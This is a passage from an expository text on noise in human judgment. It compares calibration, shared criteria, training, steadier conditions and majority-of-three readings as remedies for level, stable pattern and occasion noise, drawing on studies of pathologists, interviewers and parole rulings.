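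A rater with very little occasion noise has little to gain from either method. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After twelve practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate, and averaging their own answers no longer helped. Fiechter and Kornell suggest that experts give almost the same answer every time and should ask other people instead. Asking other people is good advice, but the study doesn't show that experts have little occasion noise. Its participants had only twelve practice trials, and the pathologists who changed a third of their diagnoses were experts.

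### Matching the remedy to the component

Averaging is expensive, so organisations also try to reduce noise at its source. Each component seems to call for a different remedy, though the arithmetic supports matching them this way better than the evidence does. Showing raters how their averages compare with their colleagues' should reduce level noise, shared criteria should reduce stable pattern noise, and steadier working conditions should reduce occasion noise.

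Calibration against colleagues suits cases like the melanoma panel, in which one expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma four times as often as another. In the most direct test, on the Swiss pathologists' Ki-67 estimates, calibration removed only about 15 percent of the variance, but three tumours per pathologist were too few to judge the method. Calibration can also reduce accuracy when the outlier is right. For example, a fingerprint examiner who reaches more definite conclusions than colleagues, with no more errors, would become less accurate by moving towards the average.

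Shared criteria should work where raters weigh the same facts differently. In Arbuzov's model, a common scoring rubric removes the effect of interviewers' private weightings, which averaging a small panel only reduces. He cites measurements showing that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones (correlations of 0.51 and 0.38), but structured interviews also use the same questions for every candidate, so the improvement may have little to do with stable pattern noise. Better criteria can also make a single rater more consistent, as the new melanoma staging rules seem to have done.

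Training changes lasting habits less than one might expect. In face matching, Carragher and Hancock report that courses lasting hours or days improved performance by around 6 percent or not at all.

Steadier conditions remove only the causes of noise that somebody has identified, and time since the last break explained at most about 9 percent of the variance in the Israeli parole rulings. Combining repeat readings reduces the noise from every passing cause, including unknown ones. When the answers are categories, the rater can take the majority of three readings. A radiologist who notices a real shadow in 70 percent of readings would then report it 78 percent of the time, but one who notices it in only 30 percent would report it 22 percent of the time. The majority rule therefore makes an error more likely if the rater already makes it in most readings.

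The split between lasting and passing noise also determines whether shared criteria help more than a second opinion. Perfect criteria would remove all the lasting noise and leave the passing noise untouched. In the table's first profession, they would reduce the total from 100 to 70, while a second opinion would reduce it to 50. In the second profession, they would reduce it to 20, far below what a second opinion achieves. Real criteria will remove only some of the lasting noise, but they may also reduce passing noise.

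None of the studies of calibration, criteria or training described here measured level, stable pattern and occasion noise in the same raters before and after the remedy. That would take one repeat test before the remedy and another after it, with a comparison group that received no remedy, because raters may also change on their own between the tests.
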